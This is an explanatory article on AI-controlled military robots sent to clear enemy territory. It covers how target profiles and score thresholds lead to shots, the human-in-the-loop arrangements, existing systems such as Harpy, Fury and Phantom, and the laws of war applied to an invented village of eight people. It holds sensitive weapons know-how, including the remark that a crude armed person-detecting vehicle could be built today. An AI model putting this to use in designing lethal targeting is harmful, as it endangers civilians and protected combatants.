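# AI-controlled military robots sent to clear enemy territory: the weapon concept and the problem of verifying that they spare civilians

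## What does it mean to load an AI into a machine and send it to clear enemy territory?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are mounted on ships and shoot at incoming missiles. The weapon discussed here is an armed robot or drone that carries a trained AI system on its own computer, and a commander sends it into enemy-held ground to remove the enemy forces there. The main difficulty is confirming that it can distinguish people it may lawfully attack from those the law protects.

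"Uploading an AI into a cybernetic brain" means copying trained software onto a computer inside the platform, which is the vehicle, drone or robot body that carries the sensors and the weapon. A technician installs it much like any other program, and no human mind is copied. The software, or onboard model, is mostly a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. "Cybernetic" comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Bareis and Bächle's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* traces the idea of self-directed weapons back at least to the cybernetics of the 1940s. It also warns that "autonomous weapon" is a vague term that people fill in with imagination, picturing anything from a robot soldier to a computer virus. The military drones familiar from the news, it notes, are mostly remote-controlled aircraft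 that perform a few subtasks on their own.

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, counts even a land mine as autonomous, because the victim's weight sets it off and no person chooses the victim. A trained model allows a weapon to react to something more complicated than weight, such as the picture of a man holding a rifle.

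### An invented village

In an invented case, an armed ground robot has orders to clear a trench and three houses at the edge of a village. Eight people are there. Five are enemy personnel: two riflemen who are still fighting, a soldier unconscious from a wound, a soldier raising his hands, and a uniformed medic carrying a pistol. The other three are civilians: a farmer carrying a long tool, someone phoning in the positions of the attacking troops, and a child. Roughly, the law allows an attack on the riflemen, and probably on the caller while the calls continue, and it protects the other five.

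The commander who activates the robot knows that enemy soldiers are in the trench but does not know about the farmer, the medic or the child.

### From sensor to shot

The robot works in a loop that repeats many times a second. An onboard model classifies what the cameras, heat sensors and microphones pick up and scores each shape, say 0.95 for "person" and 0.74 for "carrying a rifle". Software then compares the scores with the target profile, which is the set of sensed features that the weapon treats as marking a target. It also checks any other limits the commander has set, such as a map boundary or a stop time. If the scores match the profile and the limits are met, the robot aims and fires.

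The software detects the farmer as a warm upright shape with something long and thin across it, and assigns a rifle score of 0.74. If the profile requires a score of 0.7, the robot fires on him. If it requires 0.8, the robot spares him, but it will also pass over some real riflemen who are half hidden or badly lit.

At this point the machine compares numbers with a rule that people wrote earlier, for situations they had to guess at. Engineers usually say that the machine "decides". The ICRC objects to that word because, in its view, a human always makes the decision to attack and the machine carries out technical tasks. The objection is mainly about who is responsible for the result, but it also fits how the machine works.

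According to the ICRC, the robot's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a target, whether the sensors detect what the profile requires, whether the software triggers reliably, and whether the round hits what the robot aimed at. A fault in any of these can cause a wrong shot. A bad profile is probably the easiest to overlook, because the robot can shoot a medic even when every component works as designed.

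*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, compares the robot's loop of seeing and acting to that of a self-driving car, which uses closely related computer vision. Its military example is Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system. Iron Dome's radar finds an object, and its software uses features such as direction and speed to decide whether to intercept it. Those measurements largely determine whether to intercept a rocket, but there is no comparable measurement for whether a person is surrendering.

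### Where the human sits

A person can be involved in this loop to very different degrees. The official US terms in the table come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on such weapons. Academics commonly use the "loop" terms, which match the official ones only roughly.

| Arrangement | What the person does | US official term | "Loop" term |
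|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers, aims and fires from a distance | Remotely operated platform | In the loop |
| Approval of each attack | Accepts or rejects each target before the robot fires | Semi-autonomous weapon system | In the loop |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches, and can stop an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | On the loop |
| Full autonomy | Activates the weapon | Autonomous weapon system | Out of the loop |

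The differences affect the farmer's chances of being spared. An operator who has to approve the attack has at least a moment to look at the image and may recognise a hoe. A supervisor has to notice the mistake and react before the robot fires, possibly while watching several robots. Under full autonomy, no person checks the image before the robot fires.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can veto its attacks, because it can fire without further input. *Warfare* makes the same point with a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a given area. Its owner can switch it off, but it still selects and attacks targets by itself. The entry also uses "semi-autonomous" for supervised weapons, which a person can interrupt, while the Pentagon uses the term for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

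The arrangement often depends on policy as much as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out the whole mission cycle alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. The Altius could therefore belong in more than one row of the table.

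### Two definitions and their edges

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC definition is similar, with "engage" meaning to apply force, but also describes the mechanism. After activation, information from the surroundings triggers a strike on the basis of a generalised target profile, so the user does not choose, and likely will not know, which person or object will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC definition is more useful for a robot entering a village because it makes clear what the commander is giving up.

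The two bodies differ over mines. The ICRC counts them as simple autonomous weapons, while the American directive excludes them from its scope.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this shared conception the "standard view" and argue that it is too broad to be very useful in debate, since it covers decades-old missile interceptors as well as new weapons. British military doctrine in 2017 used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think that definition served a political aim, and Britain has since softened it. Because a robot can kill the farmer without understanding anything, the standard view seems the better starting point here, as it depends only on what the machine does after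 activation.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is still changing. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had not agreed on one. A United Nations expert group has since settled on a definition that is close to the American one but covers only lethal systems. In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. Lundgren and Wood were still using the directive's 2023 wording as their model in November.

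Software that only advises people falls outside both definitions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges sensor feeds into a single picture of the battlefield for commanders. It doesn't recommend actions or fire weapons, though it does influence what commanders think. The ICRC excludes such decision-support tools, as well as systems that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already chosen.

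The boundary is harder to see when the software directs other machines. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that a program which assigns targets to a fleet of drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon if no operator intervenes before the strike. That seems right under the existing definition, which depends on who selects the target and doesn't specify where the computer must be. The program is only advising if an officer picks a target from its list, but if the list goes straight to the drones, the program and the drones together are the weapon.

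### What clearing involves

In US Army doctrine, clearing an area means removing all enemy forces from it and ending organised resistance there. An order to clear specifies a place and a result, but not any particular person.

Human soldiers are used to orders of this kind. Hepworth and colleagues describe "mission command", a philosophy most Western militaries profess, in which leaders state their intent and the outcome they want and trust subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A platoon told to clear three houses works out for itself much that the order leaves unsaid, including what to do about a child on the stairs. For a robot, somebody has to turn the order into a target profile, a boundary, a time limit and a test for when the job is finished. The Department of Defense requires its autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's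 intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for further input. This rule limits where and when the robot shoots, but whom it shoots within those limits depends on the target profile and how well the model applies it.

Clearing territory differs from striking one known target, such as a radar truck that analysts have watched for two days. People have already identified the truck, and the weapon only has to find it again. The American directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank does not qualify. Just Security takes those examples to suggest that "any hostile soldier" would also be too broad. If so, a robot that clears a trench without asking for approval is an autonomous weapon almost by definition, because nobody has selected the people in the trench.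 An operator who had spotted the two riflemen from the air could designate them in advance, but the robot would then be attacking only those two men, and the houses would remain uncleared.

Simple profiles work badly in the invented village. The profile "person in enemy uniform" matches five of the eight people, but the law protects three of those five: the unconscious soldier, the one raising his hands and the medic. "Person carrying a weapon" excludes the first two if their rifles are on the ground, but it still matches the medic and puts the farmer at risk. Neither profile matches the caller. People also change category while the robot is watching. The man with his hands up may have been a third rifleman ten seconds earlier.

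Clearing territory is harder than a single strike for two further reasons. First, the robot has to establish that nobody is left. Missing one rifleman in a cellar means the mission has failed, which creates pressure to set the target profile broadly. Second, infantry clear ground partly by taking prisoners, and a robot with a gun but no hands cannot search a man, disarm him or walk him to the rear.

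Militaries today mostly avoid these conditions. According to the ICRC, forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, whereas a clearing robot would move through houses and aim at people.

### Three meanings of "verify"

Arguments about these weapons use the word "verification" for three different jobs, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

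Target verification is the legal duty to do everything feasible, in each attack, to confirm that the particular target is lawful. An operator unsure whether a man is a farmer or a fighter might zoom in, wait for him to turn, or ask a drone crew for another angle. No person can make these checks when a fully autonomous robot is about to fire, so people must either verify the target before activating the robot or rely on the robot's own classification.

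Performance verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that the machine discriminates as well as its users require. The most important measure is the wrongful attack rate, which is the share of people protected from attack whom the machine would attack when it encounters them. A robot that never fires would score perfectly on this measure, so a useful test must also report how many lawful targets the robot attacks. The Department of Defense's glossary likewise defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging. Because the farmer is one case among thousands in such a test, even an excellent result would not show whether the robot would attack him.

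In treaty verification, a state or an international body checks that another state keeps to agreed limits on weapons. If a treaty required human approval of every attack, an inspector examining the village robot would find the same gun, cameras and computer whether or not its owners had switched off the approval step.

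## How close are existing machines to doing this?

There is no public evidence that any military has sent a robot to clear ground and let it choose whom to shoot. The capabilities such a weapon needs exist, but mostly in different machines. Weapons that choose their own targets have long attacked missiles and radars, while the armed robots that fight infantry in Ukraine generally have a person at the controls.

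| System | What happens without a person | Targets | Where | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Detects, tracks and shoots | Incoming missiles | Around a warship | In service |
| Harpy | Searches, matches a signal, dives | Active enemy radars | An area set before launch | In service |
| SPICE-250 | Matches a camera image to a learned type | Types of object the user has chosen | The strike area | In service |
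| Ukraine's armed ground robots | Little; some robots drive themselves | Whatever the operator attacks | The front line | In combat |
| Bumblebee drone | Flies the last stretch | A target the crew has picked | The front line | Used in combat |
| Phantom MK-1 | Some movement | None; logistics and reconnaissance only | Dangerous areas in Ukraine | Trial of two robots; successor announced |
| Scout AI's Fury | Plans, searches and strikes | One unarmed truck | A Californian test site | In development |

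### Weapons that pick out objects

Phalanx, the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles heading for its ship. Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told Duncan (*Killer robots are on the horizon*, 2026) that many objections to autonomous weapons ignore the technology that armed forces already use. His point applies to Phalanx, but its task is relatively easy because few harmless objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile.

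Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, has more freedom because it searches for its target. The legal scholar Aurel Sari describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are military targets, compiled the library and set how close a match has to be, but which radar Harpy hits depends on the signals it receives after launch.

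Before a strike, the software of the SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb, learns what a type of target looks like, and in flight it compares the view from the bomb's camera with what it has learned. The user also sets a policy on whether the bomb may attack a secondary target. Its recognition relies on visible features that usually go with a lawful target, much as the village robot relies on a long thin shape to identify a rifle. Sari's example of an error is a sensor that mistakes an ice-cream van for a rocket launcher. Even so, a vehicle's shape is much better evidence of its purpose than a person's shape is of what that person is doing.

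### Ground robots in Ukraine

Of the countries described here, Ukraine has by far the most experience using ground robots. Its Ministry of Defence counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January through November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. Ukraine records each mission in its battlefield management system, and specialists from Brave1, a defence technology organisation, check the results. The robots, mostly under remote control, deliver ammunition, food and water and evacuate the wounded. Because the figures count transport missions, they are poor evidence about fighting.

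Some ground robots fight with remote-controlled weapons, as eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) explains. A battalion commander told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb*, that Ukrainian troops had also turned an old armoured personnel carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and driven it into Russian lines.

An assault near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, came closer to the idea of clearing. Russian Telegram channels described 28 armed Ukrainian robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists their reported weapons: two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. Defense Express describes the weapon carriers as remotely operated. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed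 robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that no soldiers went with them and that Russian drones stopped the attack.

The details may be wrong, since the numbers came from the Russian side. Ukrainian counts of Russian robots don't agree with each other either. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives the General Staff's separate tally, which stood at 3,213 since 2022.

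Recent advances in the autonomy of ground robots have mainly been in driving. In late November, a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported that a robot had covered nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* describes how soldiers first scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The robot then followed the route, using cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles.

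A few days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported another claim of a "world's first", this time by the maker of a rival system. In an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the first anywhere.

These robots were finding their way, which is a different task from finding a target. They also needed a laser scan made beforehand, which seriously limits their use for clearing enemy territory. Soldiers can scan a supply road on their own side of the front, but they can't walk through an enemy-held village with a scanner. A drone could map the streets from above, but not the cellars.

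### Drones that finish an attack alone

Drones have become more autonomous than ground robots because jamming often cuts the link to the pilot in the last seconds of an attack. A field report reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes a two-man crew flying a Bumblebee, a small attack drone with AI guidance. The crew checked the imagery and a map, agreed that they had found the right building, and flipped a switch to hand over control. The drone lost its signal on the way down, but it adjusted its own heading and speed and exploded against an outer wall. Human-piloted drones had missed the building. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any soldiers.

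The crew chose the building, so under the American directive this is a semi-autonomous attack. The software had to keep tracking a target that two people had already looked at.

*Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), which the Ugandan magazine The Independent reprinted from TIME, reports that Ukrainian drones assess targets and can attack Russian soldiers with no human in the loop once communications fail. The drone may continue towards a soldier the pilot had already selected, or it may find a new one. Only the second would make it an autonomous weapon, and it is hard to tell from outside which happened, as with the disputed reports about a Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

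### Phantom, a humanoid robot

Foundation, a San Francisco company, builds the Phantom, a humanoid robot about as tall as a man. The company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, describes something very like clearing. He says that instead of bombing a building, an army could have humanoids "walk inside that building and go directly to the target". *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes this along with an earlier remark that the first body through the door has to be "deadly", because defenders won't expose themselves to a docile one.

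The robots' work in Ukraine was much more modest. Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1s there in February 2026. They delivered and retrieved cargo in dangerous areas, according to Kravchenko's *CNBC*, a summary of the American broadcaster's report. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* summarises an interview in which Pathak says the trials also covered reconnaissance, including mapping the insides of buildings. Mapping rooms would be useful for clearing them, but it doesn't involve deciding whom to shoot.

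The Phantom MK-1 could carry only about 20 kilograms, wasn't waterproof and lacked the battery life for large-scale use, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. Other sources give higher payloads, with 25 to 30 kilograms in Politis and about 36 in Tangermann's article. When TIME's reporter visited the company, a Phantom fell to the floor more than once.

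Foundation planned its next model, the Phantom MK2, for April and had presented it by late November. The company says that the robot carries 91 kilograms, resists rain and dust, and can learn a task from as few as 60 human demonstrations. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) adds that initial production should start in early 2027, and that the company ran short of cash in October and paid its staff late. Foundation has set production targets as high as 50,000 robots by 2027, but had rolled out about ten by September 2026.

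The MK-1 has so far mostly posed with weapons. It held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle during TIME's visit, and Duncan describes it "gingerly" loading a mortar in a company video from May. Pathak said in the summer that he expected to begin testing weapon options "as early as next year". In November the company's defence work still centred on logistics, although it hadn't ruled out an armed version for the US military.

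Foundation says a human will keep the final decision to use force. But Pathak told Duncan he envisions tapering off human involvement when a robot has less than a minute to act, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

Foundation's statements about its customers also call for caution. The company has research contracts worth $24 million with the American armed forces. Pathak said it was also in talks with the Department of Homeland Security and starting to negotiate contracts with security agencies. The department replied that it had no pilot programs or active prime contracts with Foundation (*Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, 2026).

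### Scout AI's test

Scout AI, another Californian start-up, has given its software, Fury Orchestrator, more of the planning. In a test reported in the press in February 2026, a person ordered the software to deal with a blue enemy vehicle last seen at a certain place. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (trained numbers) drew up a plan and passed parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and on drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones to look for the target. One drone flew into a truck and detonated an explosive charge. Seven AI agents, programs that take actions towards a goal, shared the work, and no person stepped in after the order.

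Of these demonstrations, this one comes closest to giving a machine a mission and letting it work out the rest. But the machine had much less freedom in targeting than in planning. A person had already singled out one vehicle, described it and given its last known position, and so had arguably selected the target. Recognising a blue truck on a closed test site is also far easier than sorting the eight people in the invented village.

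Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, says such agents can replace the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and are "way better and faster and smarter". One strike on an unarmed truck supports the claim that the parts work together, but showing that the agents are better would take many trials comparing the agents with human crews, with wrong targets present. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* quotes Adcock as saying that Fury "keeps the human at the center", but in this test the human's role came at the start.

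Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development. The company has since raised $100 million and has been training its driving models on hillside trails at an American base, according to OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*. It has also cut the size of its onboard hardware by more than 90 per cent, according to Sacra's *Scout AI*. The smaller hardware makes it easier to put such a model on a small platform, where it could run without a cloud connection.

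### Why armies want autonomy

In Ukraine the most pressing reason to make robots autonomous is jamming. A robot that depends on an operator is of little use once its radio link fails, and the Bumblebee attack succeeded because the drone no longer needed the link. Clearing buildings would make the problem worse, since cellars and thick walls can block a signal even without jamming. A robot that loses contact inside a house has to stop, back out or carry on alone, and an army that wants the house cleared will be tempted to let it carry on.

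An army short of soldiers also has reason to want one person overseeing several robots, because remote control moves a soldier away from the front but still takes up that soldier's time. There were more than a thousand missions a day in November, and a 17-hour route would take an operator more than two ordinary shifts. The National Guard regiment says that self-driving lets operators concentrate on mines and enemy drones rather than steering.

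Phalanx needs to fire automatically because a missile may arrive before a sailor can react. Speed seems a weaker reason for automatic firing on the ground. A soldier entering a room may have to fire first to survive, but a robot can wait for a better look, and if it waits too long the army loses a machine. Commanders would still care about those losses, because a robot that defenders keep destroying at the door can't clear the building.

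Another reason to use these machines is to protect soldiers. Mukhina reports that Ukrainian troops once walked for days under drone surveillance to fetch ammunition. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes American soldiers at Fort Bragg testing unmanned systems in August for breaching obstacles, one of the most exposed jobs in an attack. Mike LeBlanc, a Marine veteran who co-founded Foundation, calls sending robots in place of soldiers a "moral imperative."

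This is a strong argument for robots, but a weaker one for letting them choose whom to attack, because remote control already keeps soldiers out of the line of fire. Autonomous targeting saves further lives mainly when the control link fails, operators are scarce or a person would be too slow. Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, warns that saving soldiers' lives could make war more likely, because the human toll of war "sometimes keeps us out of war".

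Supporters also say that machines could protect civilians by being more precise. American officials have said at United Nations talks that AI and automation can make force more accurate. That is plausible for a bomb that has to hit a particular vehicle. The trials of Phantom and Fury don't show whether it is true of a robot among people, because Phantom was unarmed in its trial and Fury attacked a truck.

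### What clearing would still require

Besides sorting the eight people in the invented village, a robot would have to cross ground that nobody had scanned, get through doors, climb stairs and search the cellars. None of the machines above has publicly done this whole job, even in a test.

A 2024 American exercise somewhat resembled such a mission. Slashdot's *Will America's Next Soldiers Be Machines?* excerpts a Foreign Policy account in which Army robots drove into a mock city called Ujen and fired on houses where opposing soldiers were hiding. Clearing a house also requires going inside, which is harder than firing at a known enemy position because the robot may meet someone who isn't an enemy. Taking prisoners would still need people, although Russian soldiers have surrendered to an armed ground robot.

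How soon an army could use such robots depends partly on what flaws it would accept. Adcock, who sits on the board of a humanoid-robot company, thought in early 2026 that humanoids were "probably a couple years out" from combat. But a cruder weapon wouldn't need legs. An army could probably put a person detector on an armed, self-driving vehicle now and have it fire at anyone inside a boundary. The vehicle would work badly indoors and would be likely to shoot a farmer working inside the boundary, but building it would take no scientific breakthrough.

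## What does the law require of whoever sends the machine?

The law of armed conflict has no general rule written for autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, the existing rules apply to any technology and bind the people who use the weapon. The commander who activates the village robot owes the farmer and the medic the same duties as an officer who sends in infantry does. But several of those duties concern particular people, and the commander doesn't know who is in the village.

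### The rules and whom they bind

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States is not. Many of the same rules bind non-parties as custom, which is law that comes from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation. The ICRC keeps a numbered list of customary rules that lawyers use widely, although it isn't a treaty and governments dispute parts of it.

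| Rule | Protocol I | Customary rule | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 | Direct attacks only at lawful targets |
| Direct participation | Article 51(3) | 6 | Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities |
| Doubt | Articles 50(1), 52(3) | 6, 10 (weaker) | Treat a doubtful person, or an object normally in civilian use, as civilian |
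| Hors de combat | Article 41 | 47 | Spare people who have surrendered or cannot defend themselves |
| Indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | 11–13 | Don't attack in ways that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| Target verification | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful |
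| Choice of weapon | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm |
| Cancellation | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful |

The rule of proportionality allows some incidental harm, which means harm to civilians who are not themselves the target. A commander may attack the two riflemen knowing that a bullet could hit the child, unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage.

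Article 57 addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the British military manual extends this group from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. A person belongs to the group if they have any discretion over the attack, so in the village it includes the commander who activates the robot.

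Attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify their targets, so a commander who does this and still hits a farmer has not necessarily broken the rule. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had properly identified their targets, but negotiators rejected this as unrealistic. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, including the risk to their own troops.

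### How much doubt the law allows

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Customary law is less strict. According to the ICRC, it requires the attacker to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

The United States used to reject the presumption of civilian status. Its 2015 law of war manual said that under customary international law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of legal commentaries. Another commentary in the series quotes the manual's warning that fighters would exploit such a presumption and that defenders might stop separating military targets from civilians.

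In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position, and American commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. To overcome the presumption, they need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful, and "mere speculation" isn't enough. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the time available, the danger to friendly forces and the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong. When it announced the change, the Pentagon stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

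Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, supports the presumption but doubts the test for overcoming it. Writing for the Lieber Institute, he points out that a commander can honestly believe something that no reasonable commander would. He argues that giving commanders so much discretion may cancel out the presumption.

Other countries use different standards. Sari reports that Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, that France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and that Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on how much harm an error would do.

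On a generous reading, the farmer's rifle score of 0.74 meant a 74 per cent chance that he was a fighter. Norway's test would then allow the shot, while a test of "reasonable certainty" probably would not. The American test is harder to apply because it requires an honest belief, and a robot has none. The commander must instead honestly believe that the machine will fire only at lawful targets.

### The eight people in the village

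In a war between states, the two riflemen are combatants. The commander may attack them whether they are shooting, reloading or asleep, and need not offer them a chance to surrender first.

The unconscious soldier is hors de combat (out of the fight) under Article 41 because his wound has left him unable to defend himself. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Article 41 also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker's failure to notice is no defence.

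What an attacker should recognise depends partly on what they can see. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, compares infantry in a trench, who can look at a wounded man before firing, with a helicopter crew, who often can't. The law expects more of the infantry. Wood says an autonomous weapon's sensors and distance from the fighting likewise affect what we can expect of it, and therefore where commanders may use it.

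Taken alone, this could reward an army for sending a machine that sees badly. But the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a soldier or a remote operator could have checked whether the man was conscious, the commander may have been legally required to use one of them instead.

The soldier raising his hands is protected once he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The ICRC stresses that soldiers have no single agreed way of doing this. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Putting down a rifle may also look much like preparing to shoulder it. Wood replies that the law puts the burden of making the intention clear on the person surrendering, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. That is a fair reading of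 Article 41, and the man in the village has met the burden. The ICRC thinks an army that sent many robots unable to recognise surrender or unconsciousness might also violate Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The medic belongs to the enemy's armed forces but isn't a lawful target. Medical personnel have their own protection under customary law, which Every Casualty's *Victim status* lists as Rule 25. The First Geneva Convention lets them carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so the medic keeps this protection despite carrying a pistol. A medic who joined the attack would lose it.

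The farmer is a civilian, and Article 51(2) forbids making him the object of an attack. He might still be protected even if he were carrying a real rifle. Wood notes that in some conflicts civilians regularly carry weapons because they have to.

The caller is the hardest case. Passing on the positions of attacking troops can amount to direct participation in hostilities. If it does, The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the caller remains a civilian but loses protection while participating. The ICRC says that the assessment depends on conduct, intent and causality. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is participating directly if the theft is for the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. A call to a mortar crew may look the same from across the street as a call to a frightened relative.

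The child is a civilian whom nobody may target. The child's presence also affects how the commander may attack the riflemen. A single shot at one of them might be proportionate even if a grenade thrown into the same room would not be.

A civil war would make this sorting harder. ICRC's *Civilian person* defines civilians in such a war as people who belong to neither the state's forces nor an organised armed group, and members of those groups may wear no uniform. Wood suggests not firing on people without distinctive signs until they take a direct part in hostilities. This would spare most farmers, but the robot would clear territory poorly because it would often have to wait for somebody to attack.

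### An unlawful weapon and an unlawful use

Under customary international law, a weapon is unlawful in itself if its users can't direct it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC applies this test to the weapon's normal or expected conditions of use, and a state's weapons review should identify any weapon that fails it.

Whether an attack is indiscriminate can depend on where the weapon is used. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks a certain type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, even if using it on an empty plain would be lawful.

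The crude vehicle that fires at any person inside a boundary would clearly be indiscriminate in the village, because the commander can foresee that civilians will set it off. On a stretch of front that every civilian has left, it might not be, since the rule against indiscriminate attacks protects civilians. But it would still shoot medics, as well as soldiers who were surrendering or unconscious, whom Article 41 protects. Keeping civilians away therefore solves much less of the problem when the targets are people.

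The ICRC also worries about software that nobody can understand. It considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its model keeps learning after activation and changes how it selects targets, because the user can't foresee what it will hit. Wood treats predictability as a matter of degree and asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. Freezing a model before use prevents continued learning. A frozen model could still fail a legal requirement that users explain every output, but so could almost any trained model, including the one in the SPICE-250 bomb. The ICRC's proposed ban would require only that users can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects.

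### When the commander has to verify the target

Lawyers agree that someone must verify each target. They disagree about when this has to happen if the machine chooses the target. Under one side's view, nobody could lawfully send the robot into the village.

Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable it is, decides the target's legal status, and confirms that the person or object about to be hit is the one already assessed. Sari calls the last step "individuation". An officer sending in infantry might have a drone image of a man in a trench, check how old it is, and conclude that the man is an enemy rifleman. A soldier would then make sure that the man in his sights is that rifleman and not a medic.

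Sari bases the last step first on the wording of Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", meaning particular ones. National practice and court rulings also support it. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of him. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges assessed whether attacks were lawful by looking at who was targeted in specific incidents, and refused to rely on the character of the zones where the attacks took place. The ruling makes it harder for a commander to justify clearing a trench on the assumption that everybody in it is hostile.

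If the robot picks the target, nobody can verify before activation that the individual is a lawful target, because the robot hasn't selected anyone yet. The commander can decide that enemy riflemen are lawful targets, approve a profile and set the score that a match must reach, but the machine has to determine whether a particular person matches. Sari argues that the proportionality assessment must also wait until a target is selected. Nobody can weigh the danger to a child against the value of hitting a rifleman without knowing which rifleman it is and where the child is standing.

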